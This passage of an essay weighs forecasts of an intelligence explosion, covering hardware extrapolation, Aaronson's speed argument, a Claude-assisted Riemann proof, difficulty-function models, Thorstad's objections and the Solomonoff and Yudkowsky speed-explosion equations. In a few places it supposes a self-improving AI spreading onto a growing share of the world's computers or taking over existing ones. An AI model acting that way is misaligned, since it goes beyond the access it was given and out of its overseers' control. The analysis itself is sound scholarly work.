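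Chalmers, who saw software as the bottleneck, gave a forecast between theirs. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at better than even. The three agreed that hardware was a poor guide, yet they expected very different dates. Rejecting a hardware forecast removes a reason to believe its date, but doesn't provide a reason to expect a later one.

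In a 2012 paper, Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon likewise declined to assume that hardware determines how fast software improves. MIRI's essay cites their supporting comparison of two chess programs. Deep Blue played at Kasparov's level in 1997, and Deep Junior did so in 2003 at a hundredth of the computing speed. Better programming achieved this hundredfold gain in six years, while hardware that doubled in speed every 18 months would have taken about ten.

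They made an exception for copying a brain. That would mostly mean scaling up existing techniques such as microscopy and simulation, so extrapolating hardware growth might be more useful there, although a lot of neuroscience would still be needed.

Chess also provides the best case for extending a curve. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. Of 43 people, one named the correct year, 1997. Twenty-eight named a later year and one answered "never". Forecasters who extended the trend in computer chess were almost exactly right. Muehlhauser concluded that a trend is useful only if it is regular enough to extend and a known point on it reliably means that the event has arrived. Playing strength in chess met both conditions. Computing power met the first for decades, but nobody has shown how much of it guarantees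 a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky made one argument from hardware. If AI was 5,000 years away, he asked, would people by then own moon-sized quantum computers and still fail to get human-level intelligence out of them? Aaronson doubted anyone would want a computer that big, but he called the scenario "a plausible possibility".

Some rough arithmetic makes his answer hard to accept. A graphics processor from 2020 weighs about a kilogram and performs up to 10¹⁴ operations per second. The moon's mass is about 7 × 10²² kilograms, so the same mass of these chips would perform about 7 × 10³⁶ operations per second. Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of our ancestors performed 10⁴¹ operations in total. Ignoring power and heat, the chips would perform that many in about four hours.

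To repeat evolution, researchers would have to repeat its computation, simulate the surroundings in which animals lived, and somehow select for intelligence. But 5,000 years is about ten million times as long as four hours, which leaves plenty of room for extra computation and failed attempts. With that much hardware, researchers could replace a lot of insight with brute search. So hardware, if somebody builds it, can be evidence against an extremely late date even when it can't establish a particular one. Neither man expected Moore's law to continue for 5,000 years.

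### Whether higher intelligence is only faster thought

Aaronson had "real trouble" with one idea about the singularity, that future machines would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. His doubt came from the theory of computation. A Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory, can do things that a finite automaton, a simple device with fixed memory, can't. Computer scientists believe that no kind of computer stands as far above Turing machines as Turing machines stand above automata. Beyond a certain threshold, every computer can simulate every other, though some do it more slowly. If human beings are past the threshold, Aaronson reasoned, a superintelligence would differ from them mainly in speed, and people could still understand history "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

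Hardware forecasters ought to welcome this argument. If there is nothing above human intelligence except faster thought, then once somebody has written human-level software, faster chips can supply the rest. (Chalmers would not call the result superintelligence, since he stipulated that extra speed alone doesn't count as extra intelligence.)

Universality, however, holds only if the simulator has all the time and memory it needs. Aaronson imagined a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, so that a person would need ten thousand years to follow one year of its thinking. On Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second for a brain, a person working by hand at one operation per second would take about three million years to simulate one second of thought.

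Memory causes a different problem. A person without paper has a fixed amount of memory and is therefore a finite automaton, which puts them on the lower side of Aaronson's comparison. With unlimited paper, the person could run any program. But Salamon pointed out in the comments that the same is probably true of mice. A trainer could condition them to apply Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells that can carry out any computation, while a device recorded the results. If being able to run any program with outside help is enough to understand any mind, then mice could slowly come to understand people by watching them.

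Aaronson replied that he thought the analogy was "not all that strong", but perhaps stronger than Salamon thought. He said that people can take in an arbitrary program, whereas he wasn't sure anyone could teach a rat even to compute XOR (answering yes when exactly one of two signals is present). That may be an important difference between people and rats, but following a program is much less than understanding it. Someone with enough patience could beat a grandmaster by carrying out a chess program's calculations by hand, without knowing why any of the moves was good.

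In practice, intelligence depends on what a mind can do with limited time and memory, so its methods matter as well as its speed. Deep Junior played chess as well as Deep Blue while computing a hundred times more slowly. If research methods can differ as much as chess methods, some machines could be more intelligent than people, not just faster. Chalmers mentioned the possibility that humans are already at or near a limit of intelligence, but saw little reason to believe it. The universality argument isn't a reason to believe it, because it concerns what a computer can do given enough time and memory.

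### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

A reader of the 2008 post complained that nobody could discuss greater-than-human intelligence without defining it. Aaronson said that people could at least recognize some signs of it, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers) in a second or less. William Newman, the commenter who expected software to follow hardware within a decade, thought this was "a much higher bar than necessary". He thought machines only ten or a hundred times better than people at designing AI could be enough for a singularity.

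On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they worked together for about six weeks, or 3.6 million seconds. Alpöge chose which avenues to explore, Claude proposed and developed arguments, and by the end Claude was far ahead of him. Their work clearly fails a one-second standard, but it is still a mathematical achievement that people had failed to complete in 167 years of trying.

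The AI-assisted proof may not have been beyond people, though. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and that mathematicians were still working through. If Masullo's proof is right, the AI-assisted one is not evidence that AI can think in ways people can't. The article also raises the possibility that the ability behind Claude's work doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. If so, even a one-second proof would be weak evidence of general superintelligence.

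The proof gives a good idea of what Aaronson's slow motion would be like. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and several independent programs have confirmed it. A person could in principle check it too, but at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, that would take about sixteen years, and checking every line would not necessarily mean understanding the argument. In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it.

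The months before the proof support Yudkowsky's claim that people judge such distances badly. In August 2026, *Scientific American*'s *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full one. Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, 2026) that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. The full proof followed about six weeks later.

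Muehlhauser's essay has an older example. In the early 1920s David Hilbert reportedly told an audience that probably all of them would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's Last Theorem proved, and that none would see a proof that a number built from √2 is transcendental (not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). The order has turned out to be the reverse of what he predicted. The result about √2 came within a few years, Fermat's Last Theorem was proved in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved.

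### What became of the guess

Aaronson based his forecast that superintelligence was a few thousand years away on how AI research looked in 2008 and 2009. No one can strictly refute it until a superintelligence exists, but AI research has changed a great deal since then, including in his own work. His September 2025 post, *The QMA Singularity*, concerns a problem about quantum proofs on which he had published a result in 2008, the year of his original guess. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Aaronson describes correcting GPT-5's mistakes over several rounds, much as he would with a graduate student, until it gave him something better. He thought it could help researchers who were stuck, but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper that was correct and good.

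Eight months later another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5 Pro, solved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, a geometry question open since 1946. Aaronson titled his post about it *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. Even allowing for the joke and the "possibly", that title is hard to reconcile with an expectation of several more millennia.

His objection to Kurzweil was that a machine can be possible and still be any number of years away. The objection would have been just as sound if he had guessed thirty years instead of three thousand, so he could give up his guess and keep the objection. For the same reason, the objection never supported his guess.

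## The view that each level of intelligence is harder to reach than the last

Hardware forecasters have had little besides the human brain to go on when estimating how much compute a given level of intelligence requires. Several critics of the singularity think the requirement rises so steeply from one level to the next that machines will improve more and more slowly, even if computers keep getting faster. Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that higher levels require more compute, but they disagree about how much more.

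### Three difficulty functions

The difficulty function *R*(*n*) is the compute that level *n* requires, and *C*₀ is the compute available today. If compute doubles every *d* years, the earlier formula for the wait becomes *d* × log₂(*R*(*n*)/*C*₀) years. In the examples below, compute doubles every two years and today's machines are at level 1.

With polynomial difficulty, the compute required grows as a fixed power of the level. If it grows as the cube, level 2 takes eight times today's compute, which is three doublings, or six years. Level 4 takes twelve years and level 8 takes eighteen. The level doubles every six years, so each new level takes less time than the last. Going from level 10 to level 11 takes about ten months, and going from level 100 to level 101 takes about one month.

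If difficulty grows exponentially, each level of intelligence requires the same multiple of the computing power needed for the level before it. If that multiple is 1,000 and computing power doubles every two years, every level takes about ten doublings, or 20 years, to reach.

If difficulty grows doubly exponentially, each level of intelligence takes twice as many doublings of compute as the one before. For example, if level 2 takes a thousandfold increase in compute, level 3 takes a further millionfold increase and level 4 a further trillionfold increase. If compute doubles every two years, these increases take about 20, 40 and 80 years.

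The table gives the compute that each level requires, as a multiple of today's, and roughly how many years from now it arrives.

| Level | Cubic | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 (6 years) | 10³ (20 years) | 10³ (20 years) |
| 3 | 27 (10 years) | 10⁶ (40 years) | 10⁹ (60 years) |
| 4 | 64 (12 years) | 10⁹ (60 years) | 10²¹ (140 years) |
| 5 | 125 (14 years) | 10¹² (80 years) | 10⁴⁵ (300 years) |
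| 10 | 1,000 (20 years) | 10²⁷ (180 years) | 10¹⁵³³ (10,000 years) |

Each level is harder to reach than the last, even in the cubic column, where progress speeds up. So rising difficulty alone doesn't slow progress. If hardware grows exponentially, the waits between levels get longer only if the hardware requirement rises faster than exponentially.

A ceiling on compute matters much more under some assumptions about difficulty than under others. Suppose compute stops growing after 80 years, at 10¹² times today's amount. By then, the machines have reached level 10,000 if difficulty is cubic, level 5 if it is exponential, and level 3 if it is doubly exponential. If engineers raise the ceiling by a factor of a million, the cubic machines reach level 1,000,000 and the exponential ones reach level 7, but the doubly exponential ones stay at level 3.

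### When machines design their successors

In these examples only the computers improve, but Good argues that the designers improve too. To model this, suppose a machine of level *I* does *I* units of design work per generation, and building a machine of level *J* takes work proportional to *J*ᵃ. With the scale set so that a machine of level 1 can just build one of level 2, a machine of level *I* on fixed hardware can build one of level 2 × *I*^(1/*a*).

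With *a* = 2, a machine of level 1 builds one of level 2, which builds one of level 2.83, which builds one of level 3.36. The levels converge on 4, because a machine of level 4 can build only another machine of level 4.

If the hardware doubles every generation, and twice the hardware does twice the design work, the levels become 1, 2, 4, 8. The level then doubles whenever the hardware does.

In general, suppose hardware multiplies by *h* each generation and the level of intelligence settles into multiplying by *g*. The design work required for the next machine rises by a factor of *g*ᵃ, and the design work available rises by *g* × *h*, since the designer is *g* times as good and has *h* times the hardware. Growth stays steady only if these factors match, so *g*ᵃ = *g* × *h*, and *g* is *h* to the power 1/(*a* − 1).

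When *a* is greater than 1, hardware therefore sets the long-run pace. If the hardware stops growing, *h* and *g* are both 1, and the level stops rising. When *a* is less than 1, each designer's ability grows faster than the difficulty of designing its successor, so each generation improves on the last by a larger factor, even on fixed hardware. This does not imply that the level becomes infinite.

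| *a* | Levels on fixed hardware | Limit on fixed hardware | Long-run growth per generation if hardware doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 8, 128 … | None | Runs away |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 … | None | Runs away |
| 1.1 | 1, 2, 3.8, 6.7 … | 2,048 | 1,024-fold |
| 1.5 | 1, 2, 3.2, 4.3 … | 8 | Fourfold |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 … | 4 | Twofold |
| 3 | 1, 2, 2.5, 2.7 … | 2.83 | 1.4-fold |

The threshold at 1 is less decisive in practice than it looks, because with *a* = 1.1 self-improvement levels off only after raising intelligence to about two thousand times its starting level. Self-improvement also increases the gain from extra hardware. If *a* were 2, each doubling of hardware would raise the level of intelligence by 41 per cent with human designers of fixed ability, and by 100 per cent with machines designing machines.

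### Nonlinear problems

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam works through the case where *a* is 2. He imagines an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. Its successor is 40 per cent more intelligent, the one after that gains 19 per cent, and later versions level off at twice the first AI's intelligence. These are the steps from 2 towards 4 in the sequence above.

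Naam first published the essay in 2014 with a different figure. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quotes a version in which the AI can design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. That figure seems to come from a scale on which level 1 can build only level 1, and level 2 can build only level √2, or about 1.41. That scale contradicts Naam's example, in which a team at level 1 has just built level 2. Gwern also objected that an AI could match its own intelligence by copying itself.

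Naam took the exponent from chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, yet nobody can exactly simulate a system of more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods need computing power that grows with the square of the problem's size. He suggested designing intelligence might be similar, and concluded that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty grows linearly or very nearly so.

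This is only an analogy, and it is less discouraging than he intended. With a square law, a trillion times more computing lets chemists simulate systems a million times larger. We also can't infer *a*, the exponent for designing minds, from chemistry, and nobody knows it precisely. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compared the whole question to Drake's equation for intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely either.

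In a follow-up post, Naam added that many real problems are exponentially hard, such as the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Gwern replied that the theorems about such problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need either. Programs have found exact shortest routes through up to 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1.9 million cities, they have found a route within 0.05 per cent of the best possible. Chess and Go are also very hard in the theoretical sense, but computers play both better than any human.

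That argument is a good answer to claims that complexity theory alone limits AI, but it doesn't show that designing intelligence is one of the easy cases, and *a* could still be well above 1 for reasons unrelated to worst cases.

Gwern also objected that Naam's sequence levels off only because Naam holds resources fixed. If each step takes more computation than the last, an AI can get more. This is correct, as the doubling-hardware example above illustrates, but it also supports much of the hardware forecasters' case about when a singularity could happen. An AI that starts on a small share of the world's computers could grow quickly for a while by using more of them, but after that it would have to wait for new ones to be built.

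### Whether ideas get harder to find

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that scientific understanding gets harder as it advances, an effect they called the "complexity brake". According to extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they thought deeper study of a natural system requires ever more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. Their main example was the brain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their observation that the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among neurons.

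Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* connects the complexity brake to a calculation by the neuroscientist Christof Koch. He estimated that working out all the interactions among the two million neurons of a visual cortex would take about ten million years, even if the technology improved at the pace of Moore's law. At one doubling every two years, the technology would have to double five million times, improving by a factor with about 1.5 million digits. Exponential growth in hardware can't overcome difficulty that increases this fast.

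But nobody needs to catalogue every interaction to build an intelligent machine. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three ways to get the software Allen had in mind: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves doubted that anyone could write the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, but developers have since trained very capable neural networks without that understanding.

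The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on the brain. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He adds that the growing difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove it.

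Thorstad's most relevant example is Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and companies kept chips improving at the same rate only by using far more people and money. Naam makes a similar point about Intel, which designs processors using tens of thousands of people and the processors it has already made, yet the time each doubling takes has stayed roughly constant.

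Falling productivity slows progress only if the difficulty of problems grows faster than researchers' ability. *Why AI may not foom* describes each improvement by how much it multiplies an AI's performance and how much intellectual labour it takes. If each improvement makes the AI 10 per cent better at research, progress slows only if the labour required rises by more than 10 per cent from one improvement to the next.

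By that standard, Moore's law is not a very good example for Thorstad. Chips went through about 21 doublings over those years, so an eighteenfold rise in the effort per doubling means that each doubling took about 14 per cent more effort than the last. Human researchers don't become twice as productive when chips do, so companies had to hire more of them. If AI systems running on the chips had done all the research, their capacity would have doubled each time while the work grew by only 14 per cent. In the earlier model, that is an *a* of about 0.2, far below the threshold.

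This calculation includes only research, which gives Thorstad a reply. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast but the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. New chips need factories that cost billions of dollars, which research alone can't build. The exponent for improving AI could also be very different from the one for shrinking transistors.

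### The proportionality thesis

Good's argument depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which says that any percentage gain in a designer's intelligence brings at least as large a percentage gain in its ability to design intelligent machines. For example, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its predecessor can build a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than its predecessor could build. In the model above, the thesis is true exactly when *a* is 1 or less.

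Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity. In his example, a 10 per cent increase leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Machines that improve in this way never get more than about 21 per cent above their starting point. The AI researcher Drew McDermott also pointed out that a series of exponentially smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum increase for every generation. That answers the mathematical objection, but someone still has to show that machines can keep achieving the minimum.

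His evidence that they can is fairly weak. He noted that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, "a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, before people had made the easy discoveries. He also doubts that the example is about intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers.

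Chalmers anticipated part of this second objection. He allowed that intelligence might not be the ability that matters, and restated the argument for any ability that helps produce more of itself, such as programming. Thorstad replies that the Turing example doesn't support this version either, because it is far from obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

Thorstad is right about the Turing example, but Chalmers doesn't need proportionality to hold forever. If each generation improves by 10 per cent, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, and returns can diminish by any amount after that. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses a broad class of models in which AI improves itself, and concludes that returns measured over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Later returns might be quite different, so the Turing example and Thorstad's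 falling research productivity are both weak evidence.

### What exponential hardware has bought

The best data on how performance depends on computing power come from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected records of both in five fields, then estimated how much performance rose with each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Observations | Variation in performance that computing explains |
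|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Weather forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error falls by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 18 to 22 | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 85% |

Elo points measure playing strength based on the results of games. The chess data cover programs from 1957 to 2019. The American weather forecasting agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.

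Across the five fields, exponential growth in computing produces roughly linear gains. Thorstad uses this result to argue that exponential growth in intelligence would require computing to grow even faster than exponentially.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding but could extract computing figures for only five models. They planned to study four oil companies but had usable data for only one, and they first removed from that data a trend of falling success as the easy oil ran out. A success rate also can't keep rising by 43 points with every tenfold increase in computing power, since it can't pass 100 per cent.

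The correlations also don't separate the effect of hardware from that of better programming, because programmers were improving their methods over the same years. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by citing experiments within the fields, such as running a weather model for longer to see whether the forecast improves. These experiments show that more computing power helps, but not that it accounts for 88 per cent of progress in chess. They themselves mention a finding that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer.

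If this pattern holds, it counts against an intelligence explosion but not against forecasting progress from hardware. When difficulty and computing power both grow exponentially, progress is steady. If computing power doubles every two years, a chess program gains another 242 points every 6.6 years, and a forecaster can extrapolate from that rate. Progress slows if hardware growth slows, which is why Thompson and colleagues worry about the end of Moore's law.

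Steady gains can also have large effects. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882, the highest any human has reached, with the 3358 of a leading chess program in 2016. That gap gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game and about a 99.8 per cent chance of winning a five-game match. At the rate Thompson and colleagues found, gaining 476 points takes about 93 times as much computing, or 13 years of doublings. So a program can go from an even match with the world's best human to near-certain victory even as returns diminish. The next 476 points would be no easier to gain, but AI could still have enormous effects without an intelligence explosion.

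### The evidence from evolution

Evolution has produced animals of varying intelligence, so comparing them is one way to test how much harder each level is to reach. Gwern lists neuron counts for several animals: about 250,000 in a fly, 16 million in a frog, 71 million in a mouse, 760 million in a cat and 86 billion in a human. A cat has eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem eleven times as intelligent. Gwern accepts that this looks like diminishing returns, but points out that humans still took over the planet.

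On Chalmers's scale, superintelligence is at least as far above us as we are above mice, so neuron counts allow a rough estimate of when it might come. A human has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse. If another step of that size took 1,200 times as much compute, and compute doubled every two years, superintelligence would come about 20 years after human-level AI. If larger networks also needed proportionately longer training, compute would have to grow by a factor of 1,200 squared, which would take about 41 years.

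This illustrates exponential difficulty well, but it is a poor forecast because the next step may not require the same resources as the last. Neuron counts are also a crude guide to intelligence, since an elephant has three times as many neurons as a person.

The timing of evolution is some evidence that difficulty doesn't rise very steeply with each level, at least up to the human level. Animals had neurons for more than 500 million years before anything like human intelligence appeared, but our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size in the last few million years. If each level had taken much longer than the one before, the last steps should have been the slowest. But the pace of evolution also depends on how much larger brains helped animals survive and reproduce.

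Human intelligence may also have evolved by luck. Carl Shulman and Bostrom argued that intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced them, even if it hardly ever produces intelligence, so our existence doesn't show that intelligence is easy to evolve. Chalmers agreed with them that evidence from parallel evolution avoids this problem. Octopuses evolved considerable intelligence separately from our ancestors, which suggests that it isn't extraordinarily hard to evolve. But octopuses are well below the human level, so they provide little evidence about how hard it is to get from there to human intelligence.

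None of this measures *a*. Natural selection didn't get better at designing brains as it produced larger ones, so its history can at most show how difficulty rises for a designer whose ability stays the same. Human culture is closer to Good's mechanism, because people use what they know to discover more. They have done so with brains that hardly changed, so much of the gap between our achievements and those of other primates comes from accumulated knowledge.

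### The choice of scale

Each of these arguments assigns numbers to levels of intelligence, and the choice of numbers affects the conclusion. In the exponential example, levels 1, 2 and 3 require 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 times today's compute. If someone renumbers these levels 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000, difficulty becomes linear, because a level a thousand times higher takes a thousand times the compute. Intelligence then grows exponentially along with the hardware, even though the same machines arrive on the same dates.

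In chess, the difficulty of improving depends on how strength is measured. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent. Ten times the computing adds about 242 Elo points, which multiplies those odds by about four. Difficulty is therefore exponential when strength is measured in Elo points, but polynomial when it is measured in odds, because the computing required grows as roughly the 1.65th power of the odds. Measured in odds, chess programs have improved exponentially.

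Thorstad challenged defenders of the singularity to name plausible measures on which performance has grown exponentially. Two such measures are the odds of winning at chess and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns against reading too much into the time horizon, because AI could complete routine computer work of any length and still lack creativity or the ability to learn quickly.

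Thorstad's intuition, which most people would share, is that computers haven't become 33 million times more intelligent since 1972, although the number of transistors on the best chips has grown by about that much. But this may only mean that the everyday idea of intelligence is closer to a logarithmic scale. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* defines intelligence as the logarithm of effective compute. Exponential difficulty is then true by definition, so it can't be evidence against a singularity.

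Chalmers wrote that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that match people's intuitions reasonably well. But those intuitions are vague, especially above the human level, where nobody has any experience.

The choice of scale matters less to whether self-improvement levels off on fixed hardware. The logarithms of 1, 2, 2.83 and 3.36 still approach a limit, and those of 1, 2, 8 and 128 still grow without one. To predict which kind of sequence will occur, researchers would need a scale tied to the work of designing AI. Naam's follow-up post, as Gwern quotes it, supplies one by defining intelligence as the ability to do AI research and development, so a machine at level 2 does twice as much of it as one at level 1. On that scale,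 researchers could estimate *a* by comparing how fast the work per improvement rises with how much more work each improved system can do. They can't make this comparison with the chess data, because a chess program that gains 242 points is no better at writing chess programs.

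## The view that self-improving AI breaks the hardware timetable

An AI that designed computers could run on the machines it designed, and so benefit from its own work in a way that a chess program can't. Forecasts that extend a hardware curve leave this out. They take a trend produced by human engineers and continue it unchanged into a period when machines would be doing the engineering. Some critics therefore think past growth rates are of very little use for predicting what happens once AI takes over the research.

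### The speed explosion

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff expressed this idea in equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he assumed this rate depended on the number of computer scientists. Once AI could do their job, money would buy more computer scientists, they would make computing cheaper, and the same money would then buy even more of them.

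Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, including the artificial members, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on artificial computer scientists. Then:

d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

The constant *A* is 0.173, which makes *x* double every four years when *c* is 1. When *c* reaches 2, *x* doubles every two years, and the pace keeps rising until *c* becomes infinite at a finite time. *c* reaches infinity in just under five years if *R* is 1, which is enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes between 21 and 22.

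Solomonoff set the starting point of his calculation at 2025, forty years ahead, when he expected 10,000 brain-sized machines to cost $100 million. With a budget of $10 million a year, *c* would become infinite around 2036. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high" and that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer apply. But he thought a hundredfold increase was very likely, and compared the effect to introducing relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year.

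In 1996 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, published a simpler version in an online essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes the argument. Computing speed doubles every two years, which really means every two years of research. If the researchers are AIs running on the new chips, they do the next two years of research in one year, the next in six months, and so on. The total time is:

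2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings the machines are about a thousand times faster, and only a day and a half remains before their speed becomes infinite.

Yudkowsky gave a continuous version in a 2008 blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. If computing speed grows as e^*y*, where *y* is the amount of time the researchers have experienced, and they experience time in proportion to that speed, then d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*. The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), which becomes infinite when *t* reaches the constant *C*. With a doubling every two years of research, this version reaches infinity in 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years, instead of four. It is quicker because the researchers benefit from each small improvement immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling.

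### Delays that don't shrink

The fifth doubling in Yudkowsky's series would take about six weeks and the sixth about three. But factories still have to make the chips that researchers design. Processing a batch of advanced chips takes months and building a factory takes years, and making the designers think faster does little to shorten either.

Suppose computing speed first takes two years to double, with six months spent on manufacturing and 18 months on research. If the research time halves with each doubling but the manufacturing time can't shrink, the intervals are 2 years, 1.25, 0.88, 0.69 and so on, approaching six months. Computing speed never becomes infinite in a finite time, because every doubling takes at least six months. But it doubles 14 times in ten years instead of five. A manufacturing delay can therefore prevent the singularity in Yudkowsky's series and still leave the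 old hardware timetable badly wrong.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* avoids such delays by assuming that robots' hands and sensors speed up along with the chips. Yudkowsky also considered a stall in which ten years of research produced no better chips. Researchers running at 64 times human speed would get through those ten years in about eight weeks. Faster thinking shortens delays that researchers can resolve by thinking, but it doesn't speed up physical processes. At a thousand times human speed, a day's wait for an experiment would feel like almost three years.

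Another questionable assumption is that every doubling takes the same amount of research. In the history of Moore's law, each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the last. This contradicts Solomonoff's second equation, under which the industry's growing research effort should have made chips improve faster and faster. The rising difficulty affects Yudkowsky's series much less. The intervals become 2, 1.14, 0.65 years and so on, and add up to about 4.7 years instead of four. If difficulty kept rising at its historical rate, manufacturing would be a far bigger obstacle than the extra research.

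Yudkowsky and Hutter accept that physics probably rules out infinite computation in finite time. But Hutter points out that today's computers are extremely far from the physical limits. He considers turning the planet into the best possible computer a reasonable approximation to a true singularity, because it would change the world so much.

### Who would notice

Hutter asks what explodes when only speed increases. He imagines people living as software in a virtual world while the computer that runs it gets faster. If their surroundings speed up with them, the only change they notice is that the outside world appears to slow down. Outsiders see the virtual society speed up until they can no longer follow it. Eventually they may not recognize it as intelligent, since information compressed as far as possible looks like random noise.

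If the people speed up and their surroundings don't, they have more time to think about each thing they observe, so they should make better decisions. But Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can get out of a small amount of information by thinking about it longer.

Yudkowsky wrote in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that faster minds alone missed the interesting part of an intelligence explosion, a view Vinge shared and illustrated with his sped-up dog. But outsiders would still notice the inventions. If a laboratory did a century of ordinary human research in a year, hardware progress would speed up sharply, whether or not anyone called the researchers more intelligent.

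### The date Yudkowsky abandoned

Yudkowsky's date of 2021 came from the same essay. According to Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, which reproduces its opening, he combined current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. (A commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version older than one updated in 2000, so he may have added the date after 1996.)

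If the last stage takes four years, a singularity in 2021 implies human-level AI in about 2017. The argument that AI would break the hardware curve therefore relied on that curve for almost all of the time before the singularity. Solomonoff's argument did too, with forty years of ordinary progress before an 11-year explosion.

In an email soon afterwards, *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), Yudkowsky called the calculation an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument", and said that nothing justified an endless series of 18-month doublings. Three years later a reader worked out that the curve should go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky (2001) replied that the series was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that it couldn't begin until human-level AI existed. He expected superintelligence within a couple of weeks after that, because the AI could improve its own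 software and take over existing computers without waiting for faster ones.

He now says on his website that the singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law". At first, rejecting hardware trends did not make him cautious about dates. In the 1998 email he said he could build a superhuman AI within five years if he had a brain's worth of computing power and an effort the size of the Manhattan Project.

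### Moore's law and the speed of its researchers

Kurzweil's dates require the hardware curve to stay on course for at least fifteen years after machines can do the engineers' work. In his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil at a talk around 2004 whether AIs that thought thousands of times faster than people wouldn't spend thousands of years' worth of thought on better chips and finish much sooner. Kurzweil answered that faster research by AI was what would keep Moore's law on track.

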